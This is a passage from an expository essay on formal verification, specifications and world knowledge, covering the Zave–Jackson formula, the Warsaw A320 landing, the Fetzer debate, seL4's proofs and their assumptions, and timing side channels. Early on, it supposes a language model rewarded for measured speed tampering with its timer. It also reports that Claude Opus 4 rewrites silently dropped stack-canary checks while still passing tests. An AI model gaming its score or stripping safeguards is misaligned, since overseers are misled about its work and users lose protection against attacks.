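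Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. It also did worse when moved to another part of the same chip. The circuit apparently relied on analogue effects between neighbouring cells, which the chip's digital rules leave out. A search using a simulator that followed only those rules could not have found it.

If code has been proved correct, and the proof relies on an accurate description of the processor, only the code's speed depends on the chip's undocumented physical behavior. Code tuned too closely to one chip may run slowly on the next, but it will still multiply correctly.

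So the premise that the score comes from the formal model holds for SLOTHY but not for CryptOpt. This weakens the wider argument less than one might expect, because each comparison brings in only one number from outside the model. CryptOpt's search stores the current program and its timing but no description of the processor, yet the code it produces reflects facts about Intel's chip.

A language model rewarded for measured speed is different because training changes the model itself and can teach it regularities of the timing machine. The candidate code also runs on the same machine as the timer, so if it could reach the timer, it could improve its score without running any faster. CryptOpt can't generate such code because it picks from a fixed list of harmless arithmetic instructions, but a model that writes arbitrary assembly has no such limit unless someone imposes one.

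### The secret comparison

Speed can also conflict with something the specification leaves out. Suppose a function on a server compares a 16-byte secret with a guess that somebody sends. The specification requires the function to return true if all 16 bytes are equal and false otherwise.

The obvious program checks the bytes one by one and returns false at the first mismatch. For a random guess it reads 1.004 bytes on average, while a program that always checks all of them reads 16. Both satisfy the specification, so an optimizer that scores average running time will choose the early exit, even if the old program was deliberately written to check every byte. Mazzucato and colleagues use almost this pair of programs as their running example of functionally equivalent programs, where the early exit leaks the secret through its running time.

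Suppose an attacker can time each call exactly and sends 256 guesses that differ only in the first byte. The function stops after one byte for 255 of them. For the remaining guess it goes on to the second byte, which takes slightly longer, so the attacker learns the first byte. The attacker then keeps that byte and varies the second. Finding all 16 bytes this way takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, without the timing. Real timings are noisy, but even if the attacker had to repeat each guess a thousand times to average out the noise, the total would be only about four million.

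Running time is one side channel, a route by which information leaks through something the specification doesn't describe. Lampson described another in 1983. The Tenex operating system compared passwords character by character. An attacker could place a guess in memory so that the character being tested was the last one before a page that didn't exist. Tenex reported a bad password if that character was wrong, but a different error if it was right, because the comparison then continued onto the missing page. Guessing a password of n characters took about 64n tries on average instead of 128ⁿ/2.

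Cryptographers repair the specification by adding a constant-time clause. In the version used by Mazzucato and colleagues, any two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same list of events, even if their secrets differ. An event is a read or write at a particular memory address, or a jump from one instruction to another.

The program with the early exit breaks this clause. It reads one pair of bytes if the first byte of the secret doesn't match the guess, and two if the first matches but the second doesn't. A program that satisfies the clause goes through all 16 pairs, computes for each a value that is zero only if the two bytes are equal, merges these values into a running total, and checks the total only at the end. Its list of events depends only on the length of the secret and the addresses, which are public. The clause would also have stopped the attack on Tenex, since memory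 accesses are on the list.

A Hoare triple describes a single run, so it can't directly express that two runs produce the same list of events. One workaround is to write a function that computes the list from the public inputs alone, and prove that every run produces that list. For one routine of 1,033 instructions, this lengthened the proof by about a seventh, from 2,303 lines to 2,633.

The clause is easy to add for anyone who thinks of it, but the statement "return true if the bytes are equal" doesn't imply it. It comes from people who knew that attackers can measure how long a program takes. The clause doesn't mention time, because the number of clock cycles depends on the hardware in ways that the formal model doesn't describe. Someone had to know that memory addresses and jumps affect timing, and that division can take longer for some numbers than for others (the semantics leaves such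 instructions out). Attacks that exploit a processor running instructions before determining whether they are needed are still future work for Mazzucato and colleagues.

When Amazon's engineers published the RSA work, their proofs did not yet cover timing. They avoided secret-dependent jumps and memory accesses by discipline, and timed the code on inputs with very different numbers of 1 bits. AWS (2026) lists constant-time behaviour among the properties it has proved for the assembly code of ML-KEM and of ML-DSA, a signature scheme. In CryptOpt, the protection comes from the search, which never makes a memory access depend on a secret.

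Language models have already removed a safeguard that no test required. GCC can place a random value, called a stack canary, next to a function's return address and check it before the function returns. If an attacker overflows a buffer to overwrite the address, the canary changes too, and the program stops. Wei and colleagues found that roughly a quarter of the Claude Opus 4 rewrites they analysed had dropped this check and still passed all their tests. A proof of equivalence might well have allowed the change too, because the canary has no effect in a program without memory errors.

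## Why a specification has to describe the world

The constant-time clause came from people who knew that attackers can time a program. Critics of the closed-domain argument think that most specifications of useful software depend on such knowledge of the world. They accept that a proof can show that a program satisfies its specification, but they argue that someone has to know enough about the world to write a specification that captures what people want.

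### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

The usual vocabulary for this reply comes from Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist who worked with him in the 1990s. They distinguish the machine, which is the computer running the program to be written, from the environment, which is the part of the world the machine will affect. A requirement is a condition that people want to be true in the environment. Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". Someone ordering a lift control system, for example, wants the car to come when a person presses the button, and can explain this without mentioning a computer.

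The machine has direct contact with only a small part of the environment. In an example from Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997), it can switch the lift's motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, but it gets no direct information about the car's position or the passengers. In this vocabulary, a specification is a condition on these shared events and states alone, so a machine can satisfy it without help. Getting from the specification to the requirement takes domain knowledge, which consists of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The relation between the three is

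W, S ⊢ R

where W is the domain knowledge (W for "world"), S is the specification and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from W and S. Jackson's paper has E, for environment, instead of W. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

In the lift example, W contains two facts. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. S requires the machine to stop the motor as soon as the sensor at the requested floor comes on. A rising car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, so it coasts to rest 0.25 inches below it, which is close enough to satisfy R.

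Suppose a mechanic fits a stronger brake, so that the car coasts only 5 inches. It stops 3.25 inches below the floor, and passengers trip on the step. The program still satisfies S, and the proof is still valid, but W has changed.

Verification shows that the program satisfies S. A formal proof can also show that W and S together imply R, and van Lamsweerde calls this a satisfaction argument in *From Worlds to Machines*. But no proof can show that the car coasts 8 inches. Someone has to measure that distance, and measure it again after the mechanic has worked on the car.

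Jackson requires R to follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so any fact about the environment that the deduction relies on has to appear in W, where people can check it. Writing W down may also reveal that no program can meet the requirement. For example, a customer might want the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift can't detect who pressed which button or who got out, so no condition on the motor and sensors can guarantee this.

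### The Warsaw landing

Jackson's best-known example is about landing an aircraft. Jet engines can reverse their thrust to slow an aircraft on the runway, but reverse thrust in the air is catastrophic, so the software has to block it until the aircraft has landed. Van Lamsweerde credits the example to Jackson's 1995 book *Software Requirements & Specifications*. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, set it out in four statements:

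- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the machine detects pulses from the wheel sensors.
- W, about the aircraft: it is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- W, about the sensors: they send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.

If all this is true, an aircraft moving on the runway has turning wheels, turning wheels produce pulses, and pulses make reverse thrust available, so R follows. But on a wet runway a tyre can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without turning. The wheels then produce no pulses, and the pilot can't reverse the thrust even though the aircraft is moving on the runway. The program has done exactly what S requires, and the deduction of R was valid, but the statement that a moving aircraft's wheels turn was false.

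Atlee and colleagues connect this analysis with Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993, killing two of the 70 people on board. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident might have resulted from the false belief about the wheels.

The official report, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives a different account. The reversers would deploy only if the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. They did not depend on wheel signals. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, would open on the same condition or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

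The crew had heard warnings of wind shear and approached about 20 knots faster than the recommended speed. They banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The commission concluded that the pilots thought both gears were down. About four seconds later they selected full reverse thrust, but the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The software did not release the spoilers and reversers until the left gear touched down, nine seconds after the right one and 1,525 metres along the runway. The reversers took another five seconds to reach full power.

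The aircraft also aquaplaned, probably from the beginning of the rollout. The aquaplaning weakened the braking but did not cause the reversers to stay locked, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The pilots had not reacted to a tailwind well above the aircraft's limit, and they could still have broken off the landing. The commission added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the braking systems because the crew couldn't override the lock, and it recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Reliability requirements* states that the inquiry showed the braking software had operated according to its specification. The commission didn't put it that way, but its account of the landing is consistent with that claim.

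So the accident is a poor example of aquaplaning defeating a wheel sensor, but it still illustrates the formula. With the real S, the deduction relies on a different part of W, the assumption that an aircraft on the runway compresses both shock absorbers. This was false for nine seconds, at least if an aircraft with one gear on the ground and the other barely touching counts as on the runway.

Jackson wanted each basic term in a requirement to have a designation, an informal rule for recognizing the thing it refers to. For example, "x is the mother of y" leaves open whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count, while "x is the genetic mother of y" does not. He thought a missing designation had contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed only whether the electromagnet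 that moved the valve had current.

Formal notation can help with part of this work. Ladkin (1995), in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, used formal diagrams to restate and complete the flight manual's description of the brakes. Such a diagram can reveal a case the manual doesn't cover, but not how hard an aircraft presses on the runway when it lands in a crosswind.

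### The relocation argument

The reply to the closed-domain argument can now be put as four premises:

1. A proof of correctness shows only that the program satisfies S.
2. Someone has to choose S.
3. Choosing S well requires W, because S yields R only together with W.
4. W is open-ended, meaning that no formal rule determines in advance which facts about the world matter.

It follows that a specification does not remove the open-ended part of programming but relocates it to the specifier.

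Premise 1 follows from the definition of verification. Premise 2 holds even when an old program serves as the specification, because somebody had to decide what the old program should do. Premise 3 fits what requirements engineering researchers report. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of that literature, describes requirements validation as "highly dependent on domain knowledge".

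The argument depends most on premise 4. Jackson defends it by arguing that an unlimited number of considerations may bear on a statement about the environment, so any general statement may have endless exceptions. People may disagree about whether one car hit another, but they agree about whether someone hit a key on a keyboard only because engineers designed the keyboard to settle the question. In airline software, even the word "flight" is hard to define. It is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight, or whether two aircraft that share the passengers of one busy shuttle service make one flight or two.

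Van Lamsweerde's main example is a handbrake that should release itself when the driver wants to start. The software can't detect what the driver wants, but it can detect that the engine is speeding up, which happens when the driver presses the accelerator. However, the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner comes on, so on a hot day the handbrake might release while the driver is still waiting for a passenger. An engineer asked to list everything relevant to handbrakes would probably not have included the air conditioner.

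One method for finding such facts is what van Lamsweerde calls obstacle analysis. Engineers suppose that each assumption is false and ask what could have made it false, repeating the question until they reach causes whose likelihood an expert can judge. Then they change the requirement or the design, for example by using a button to release the handbrake. This organizes the search, but someone still has to know facts such as how air conditioners affect engines.

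W also doesn't have to be complete. Jackson asks only that a designation be good enough for the world as it will be during the system's lifetime. The rule "b is a bird" may be good enough for a children's zoo, but not for research on evolution. Premise 4 therefore implies only that specifiers can't prove they know enough, not that they always fail.

### Smith, Fetzer and Fetzer's critics

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a similar argument about models in general. His paper *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war, begins with a false alarm from October 1960. An American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up echoes from the rising moon. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

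Smith pointed out that programmers write programs in terms of a model of the world, and that every model leaves things out, but the computer acts in the world itself. Logicians have a theory of how formulas relate to models, but there is no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. Smith thought that a proof of "correctness" shows only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, are consistent with each other. A proof that the warning system met its specification would not have helped if the specification had ignored the moon.

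James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, criticized verification on different grounds in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an abstract machine, where axioms define the effect of each instruction, from a physical machine, where the effect depends on electronics. A proof about the abstract machine can be conclusive, but a proof about the physical machine must assume that the hardware behaves as the axioms describe, and only observation can support that assumption. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

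Ten computer scientists, including David Gries, Nancy Leveson and Peter Neumann, replied in a joint letter calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They objected that Fetzer had misdescribed the field, since people who verified programs did not claim an absolute guarantee about physical hardware. Hoare's concession about the electronics supports them on this point. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic to Fetzer in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989). They thought specialists understood the limits of their proofs but had given outsiders a different impression.

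Some outsiders still have the impression that verified software is free of bugs or can't be hacked. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that in February 2018 Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning the verified kernel seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the kernel's developers publish the assumptions behind their proofs.

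Fetzer was right that a proof about a program can't by itself guarantee what a physical computer does, and his critics were right that this is no reason to give up verification. Fetzer's argument mainly concerns the premise that the semantics matches the real machine, while Smith and Jackson were mainly concerned with whether the specification suits the world outside the computer. Jackson thought the difference mattered in practice because engineers build computers to behave as the manual describes, so a programmer can rely on an instruction to copy a value from one register to another, whereas nobody designs the weather or car drivers to match a description.

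### Proofs against an adversary

Security makes W harder to get right because attackers look for false assumptions, whereas physical failures, such as a lift's brake wearing out, are not deliberate.

A proof of security can only cover adversaries included in its model. Murray and van Oorschot note that a "secure" system might be one that withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks by someone with specified abilities. They think many academics mean the last of these, while non-experts who hear that a system is "proved secure" tend to think of all possible attacks.

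A proof by Khakpour and colleagues was meant to establish that a program running on an ARM processor does not leak information to another program in a separate area of memory. Their model describes the registers, the memory and a few other parts of the processor's state, but it has no clock, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who can measure time.

The model may also be wrong about what an attacker can change. Formal descriptions of memory usually assume that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a row-hammer attack, the attacker accesses some memory cells so often that nearby cells change value. The theorem is about the model, so it still holds, but the attack may defeat the real system.

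The Spectre attack, which became public in January 2018, exploits another gap of this kind. Suppose a program reads item i of a list only after checking that i is smaller than the length of the list. If the list has 16 items and i is 1,000, the program as written never reads anything. But many processors guess the result of the check and start reading before the check finishes. If the guess is wrong, they undo the read, but it leaves a trace in the cache, which an attacker may be able to detect. A proof that only the listed variables can affect the cache would be valid in a model without such guesses, but its conclusion would be false for the real chip.

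Researchers can add guessing to the model, much as cryptographers added the constant-time clause. Murray and van Oorschot warn that the models may need to include some other exotic processor feature next year. They still see value in the proofs, and quote an earlier paper in which Herley and van Oorschot argue that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. A security reviewer can then spend less time on the code and more on questions such as whether an attacker has a clock.

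### Who needs the knowledge

The relocation argument shows that somebody needs knowledge of the world, but it does not show that the programmer needs it, or an optimizer that later works on the program. In the formula, W helps to justify S, but once S is fixed, the proof that a program satisfies it does not use W. Jackson's 1997 paper states that a specification lets programmers reason about their software without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement. In the lift example, a programmer can write code that stops the motor when the sensor comes on without knowing how far the car will coast, or even that there is a car.

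The argument is therefore compatible with the weak claim that a system can write and optimize code under a specification without a world model. It contradicts only the stronger claim that specifications could make all of software development independent of the world. Even Dijkstra did not believe that, since his firewall left the world on the user's side.

Jackson later went further. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, he rejected Dijkstra's firewall because a specification tacitly relies on what the programmer already knows. He argued that somebody who had never heard of prime numbers, or of multiplication and division, could not write a program to print the first thousand primes. This is true of a human who receives the instruction in English, but a formal specification can define a prime as a whole number greater than 1 whose only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. A search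 program can test candidates against this definition, and the mathematical knowledge it needs is already part of the formal system.

Jackson's argument about physical systems is stronger. Programs may affect each other through the physical world as well as through the computer. If one program controls a building's heating and another its windows, each changes the temperature that the other measures. He concluded that for such systems a clear formal specification that separates the software from its surroundings is "simply impossible". The lift seems to be a counterexample, because a condition on the motor and sensors is enough to specify its basic operation. Perhaps the separation gets harder as a system gains features that interact. If so, there would be no good specification to give the programmer, and the question of how much the programmer must know would not arise.

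A programmer's knowledge can also help when the specification is wrong. Someone who has flown through a storm might ask what the reversers should do when only one landing gear is firmly on the ground. An implementer who knows nothing about aircraft would satisfy the specification without objecting, so the specifier would lose a chance to catch the error.

### Whether specifying is easier than programming

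The formula and the examples show that the difficulty has moved, but not whether it is as large as before. Specifying might be much easier than programming, or it might be most of the work.

Kleppmann observes that specifications are much quicker to write than proofs, but that is a different comparison, since most programmers never write proofs. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in a computing magazine, claims that errors occur at least as often in specifications as in implementations. Jackson thinks that most failures have causes other than a program's failure to satisfy a given specification, but neither he nor the opinion piece gives a count.

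A count of errors found in use would also be hard to interpret. Testing and proof remove mistakes where the program departs from its specification, but they miss many mistakes in the specification itself. The errors that remain will tend to be specification errors, even if specifying is easy. An informative study would record every mistake as it occurred, including those that engineers caught early.

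A better test would compare the time needed to write and validate a specification with the time needed to produce the whole program in the ordinary way, because programmers who work without a formal specification still have to find out what the software should do. If the specification took a tenth as long, most of the difficulty would lie in the implementation, but if it took nearly as long, automating the implementation would save little.

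The opinion piece estimates that 8 to 10 composable specifications of basic software infrastructure would take 100 to 120 person-years, or roughly 10 to 15 each. It gives no matching figure for writing that software, so the estimate doesn't show which takes more work.

The length of a specification is a poor measure of the effort that went into it. According to Murray and van Oorschot, Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

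Researchers could also have several teams independently write a specification from the same requirement, with the same access to users. Where two specifications differed on how the program should behave, the researchers could ask the users which behaviour they wanted. If the specifications mostly agreed, and users rarely rejected the behaviour the teams had agreed on, specifying that kind of software would look easy. If the teams often disagreed, or had to keep rewriting their specifications once people used the program, that would suggest that most of the work is finding out about the world.

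## What seL4's proofs cover and what they assume

The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, recorded how long it took them to specify it, write it and prove it correct. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a bug anywhere in it can damage everything else on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, but seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves file systems, networking and almost all device drivers to ordinary programs. It keeps only what those programs need to share the machine, such as threads, memory mappings and a way to call one another. A program can use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for it, a token that identifies the object and the permitted uses.

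Klein, Andronick and colleagues described the kernel and its original proof in *seL4* (2010). The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. They proved that the C code always does only what the specification allows, a property known as functional correctness.

### From security properties to machine code

seL4 has two specifications in the proof assistant Isabelle. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, describes what users can observe of each kernel operation. The executable specification, 13,000 lines long, describes how the kernel carries out each operation, but without the optimized data layouts of the C code. The developers first wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell. They translated this prototype into C by hand and used a tool to translate it into the executable specification.

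The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how the abstract and executable specifications differ. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does no useful work. A kernel that always picked the idle thread would therefore satisfy the abstract specification, though it would never run a program. The executable specification rules this out by requiring the scheduler to go through the queues from highest to lowest priority and take the first thread that is ready.

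The proof is by refinement, as in Lampson's cache example, first from the abstract specification to the executable one and then to the C code. In the model, user programs may change whatever they have access to in any way, so the theorem also covers buggy and malicious programs. Isabelle lets its users skip a proof by typing "sorry", and the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009.

Functional correctness does not show that the specification is good. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, describes how the researchers checked the specification by proving properties that people expect of a kernel. They showed that it enforces integrity (no program changes data without permission), confidentiality (no program learns data without permission) and availability (no program interferes with another's access to resources). The C code refines the specification, so it has these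 properties too.

seL4's security proofs hold only if somebody sets the system up properly. The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, explains in *seL4 Proofs* that isolated components must not have write access to each other, and that confidentiality holds between separate scheduling domains, not between arbitrary threads. Developers can specify in a special language which capabilities each component gets, and on some configurations a verified program then sets up the system to match. So whoever builds a drone or a car on seL4 has to write another specification and know which parts of the vehicle need to communicate.

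The processor runs machine code, not C, so the seL4 team built tools to prove that the machine code GCC produces behaves as the C code does (Heiser 2020). The tools use a formal description of the processor's instructions. They let the team use GCC, an ordinary compiler, instead of a verified one such as CompCert. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, this step exists for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. On other processors, users still have to trust the compiler.

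### What the proof cost and what it changed

The abstract specification took about 4 person-months, the Haskell prototype 24, and the C code 2. The proof came to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, eight times as much work as the other three combined. About 9 of those years went into reusable tools and libraries. Of the 11 spent on seL4 itself, 8 went into connecting the abstract specification to the executable one, and 3 into connecting the executable specification to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take them about 6 person-years.

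These figures don't show whether specifying is easier than programming. The abstract specification took less than a seventh of the 30 months, but the team made many of its design decisions while working on the prototype, and the abstract specification changed a lot afterwards. The C code took only 2 months because nearly everything had already been decided in an executable specification longer than the code itself.

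Proving that the two specifications matched led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. Typical bugs were a missing check on user input, or a side effect in the middle of an operation that broke a condition the rest of the kernel relied on.

The proof uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, 16 of which were also found by testing, early use and automatic code analysis. Most of the bugs were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update, though many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. None came from a flawed algorithm, which Klein and colleagues attribute to the precision of the specification that the programmers worked from.

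This is good evidence for the weak claim that an implementer with a precise enough specification needs to know little else. The C programmers did not have to think about what anyone would use the kernel for. The design errors were in the specifications, and the proof exposed them as conflicts between the two specifications, or between a specification and a condition that was supposed to hold throughout. A person then had to decide which side was wrong.

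The work needed for later changes varies greatly. The developers once added a system call that performs a short, fixed sequence of existing calls. They designed and wrote it in a day and proved it in less than a person-week. Another change, to make calls between programs faster, affected under 5% of the code but broke conditions that much of the proof depended on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year.

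### The list of assumptions

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what has to be true for the theorems to apply to a real machine.

The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's original 8,700 lines of C. The other 1,200 or so are boot code, which brings the machine into the state where the proof begins. The proof also left out about 340 lines of Arm assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.

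The kernel also manages caches, including the one that stores recent address translations. The proof assumes that the cache-management operations are correct and that they don't affect what the kernel does. The Foundation notes that the second assumption is true if the kernel uses these operations correctly.

The proofs cover virtual memory only in part. The kernel uses it to keep programs apart, and the proofs cover that use. But the kernel also reaches its own data through virtual memory, and there the model assumes that memory behaves normally. The team proved the conditions it thought this assumption needed, but Isabelle did not check that the list was complete, so readers have to trust that nobody forgot one.

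The model also assumes that only the processor writes to memory, but some devices write to it directly. A network card, for example, may copy an incoming packet to an address that its driver has chosen. If a faulty driver gave the card an address inside the kernel, the card could overwrite the kernel, and the theorem would no longer apply to the machine. Users can avoid this by verifying such drivers. Many machines also have a unit that restricts where devices may write, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists it among the features that the proofs do not yet cover.

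Finally, the hardware must behave as formally described. It won't if someone has tampered with it, if it overheats, or if a cosmic ray flips a bit.

The Foundation also assumes that the logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but it considers errors there very unlikely. It advises anyone concerned about the proof to worry about the other assumptions instead.

### Timing channels

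The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model contains every route by which information could leak. The Foundation writes, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers leaks through what the kernel stores, but not leaks through timing.

Suppose program A holds a secret bit, and the system is meant to prevent A from sending program B any information. If the bit is 1, A reads enough memory to push B's data out of the cache. If it is 0, A does nothing. When B next runs, it times how long it takes to read its own data. Slow reads mean 1 and fast reads mean 0. By repeating this, A can send B a message of any length, even though the kernel passes no data between them and B reads only memory it is allowed to read. A secret key can also leak this way when A isn't designed to send it, if A's memory use depends on the key.

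The model has no cache and no clock, so B ends up in the same state whether the bit is 0 or 1, and the theorem that B learns nothing is true of the model. The same omission of timing let an attacker recover the secret in the byte-by-byte comparison. Adding the constant-time clause to A would help only if somebody could rewrite A.

Nobody can simply add time to the model, because the official description of a processor's instructions deliberately omits how long they take. Heiser recounts that his colleagues worked out upper bounds on how long each kernel operation could take on an Arm processor, but the analysis went out of date after Arm stopped publishing its instruction timings. The group has since redone it for RISC-V processors whose designs are open source. Such bounds help guarantee that a brake controller gets its turn in time, but they don't close the channel, because B can learn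 from any difference in speed, even when every operation finishes well within its bound. Researchers are working on ways for the kernel to prevent these leaks. For now, Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* advises dealing with them empirically, which means measuring real machines.

### Attacks on seL4-based aircraft

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for several tests in which people tried to break seL4. Its program on high-assurance military systems used a small quadcopter and then Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. According to Cofer (2018), the team first wrote down assumptions about the system and its potential attackers, then derived the security requirements from them.

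According to Aviation Today's *DARPA program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* (2016), the team gave its quadcopter software to professional hackers from two outside firms at the end of each 18-month phase. By May 2016 the hackers hadn't broken into anything the team had developed. In one of these tests, in August 2015, they could start from inside the system. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* reports that the quadcopter's seL4 computer handled communication and encryption and also ran a copy of Linux that the team had put there for the hackers to attack.

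Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) adds that hackers could still disturb the camera over an unprotected Wi-Fi link, but could not reach the flight controls or the encryption from there. The helicopter faced rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attack took over some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. In 2021 DARPA invited visitors at the hacker conference DEF CON to "steal this drone", and Heiser writes that nobody compromised it.

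These results are consistent with the integrity theorem, and they also cover the real hardware, drivers and configuration, which the theorem assumes to be correct. But a failed attack shows only that these attackers found no way in with the time and tools they had. The project also changed much more than the kernel, so the results can't be credited to seL4 alone.

The helicopter also shows a limit of isolation. Its camera can lock on to a spot on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the aircraft then circles that spot. If an attacker took over the camera software and sent false coordinates, the kernel would let the message through because it would travel along a permitted channel. Another component would have to detect that the coordinates made no sense, and its designers would need to know where the helicopter was supposed to be.

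### Errors found since 2009

By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors is finished, which completes the proof of security isolation on those processors. A version of the kernel that strictly limits each program's processor time now has a functional-correctness proof on RISC-V, and the team is adapting that proof to 64-bit Arm. On 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, only functional correctness is proved, and no proof yet covers a kernel running on several processor cores.

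The Foundation states that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009. In the same period, people found defects in the unverified configurations. They also found small defects in verified configurations, in every kind of code that the proofs leave out.

Some errors in unverified configurations were serious. On x86 processors with support for virtual machines, a bookkeeping mistake let a program with the right capabilities crash the kernel. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) traces it to version 4.0.0. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a worse error, in which a malicious virtual machine and its supervising program could together run code of their choice inside the kernel.

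Two errors fixed in the 2026 release also affected verified configurations. On 32-bit Arm, a program could remove part of a memory mapping while keeping a capability for the page, and then ask the kernel to perform a cache operation on that page. The kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, so the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the whole system crashed. This error was in every earlier version. In the other error, the kernel failed to save and restore a processor register when switching between threads, so one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The proofs assume that cache operations and context switching work correctly.

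An older error resembles Lampson's example, in which the cache and main memory hold different values. When the kernel cleared a page for reuse on certain Arm processors, the zeros did not reach main memory. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) acknowledges that this breaks functional correctness in one sense, because a program that bypassed the cache could still see the old contents. The kernel's specification doesn't distinguish between the copy in the cache and the copy in main memory.

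The 2024 release also fixed a different kind of error, in which several operations overwrote a register that describes the message the kernel is returning. Commenters in *The SeL4 Microkernel*, a Hacker News discussion, looked up what seems to be this fix and reported that the specification itself had allowed the overwriting, and that the developers had to amend both the code and the proof. If they are right, the kernel had been following its specification, and the Foundation's record of no functional-correctness defects stands, even though users got a damaged message. The Foundation tests even verified code partly to find out whether the kernel does what its developers intended.

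Proving a further property can sometimes reveal such an error. While proving integrity for 64-bit Arm, a researcher noticed that the kernel could undo a program's changes to its timer settings. Functional correctness had already been proved for that processor, so either the specification allowed the mistake or it fell under one of the proof's assumptions.

### Two readings of the list

The Foundation sees the list of assumptions as a great gain because it helps reviewers decide where to look, as Herley and van Oorschot argued for formal guarantees in general. Most of the errors reported in verified configurations have been in areas the list identifies as possible sources of error. The list also reduces the work of auditing. For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, the developers examined the code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover, and thanked the AI company Anthropic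 for reporting a number of the issues.

On a more sceptical reading, each item is a claim that the proof depends on but cannot establish, so it belongs under W in the formula W, S ⊢ R. The list's shortness is then less reassuring, because the single line "the hardware works correctly" covers an entire processor.

Both readings are right, but they apply to different assumptions. The assembly and boot code are programs, and more work could bring them inside the proof. The Foundation points out that researchers elsewhere have verified assembly code, and that its own team once verified an earlier version of the boot code. Covering the caches would require a model of them, which someone would have to check against real chips. The crash on 32-bit Arm depended on what a processor does when it receives a cache instruction for an address that is no longer mapped, which people learn from Arm's documentation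 or by trying it.

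## CompCert and errors in the description of languages and machines

Gaps in a formal model, like the one behind seL4's crash on 32-bit Arm, cast doubt on the assumption that the semantics matches the real language and machine. CompCert, the verified C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues first released in 2008, is a favourable test of this assumption. The requirement that a compiler produce machine code that does the same thing as the source program is already close to a formal specification, and nobody has to find out what passengers or pilots want. If a verified compiler still produces wrong code, the likely reason is that the description of C or the processor is wrong, or that part of the compiler lies outside the proof.

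### The theorem and its two descriptions

The theorem in CompCert's manual applies to every C program that the compiler accepts. If the compiler translates the program without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of the resulting code "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors" of the program. (A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this too, though it would not have many users.)

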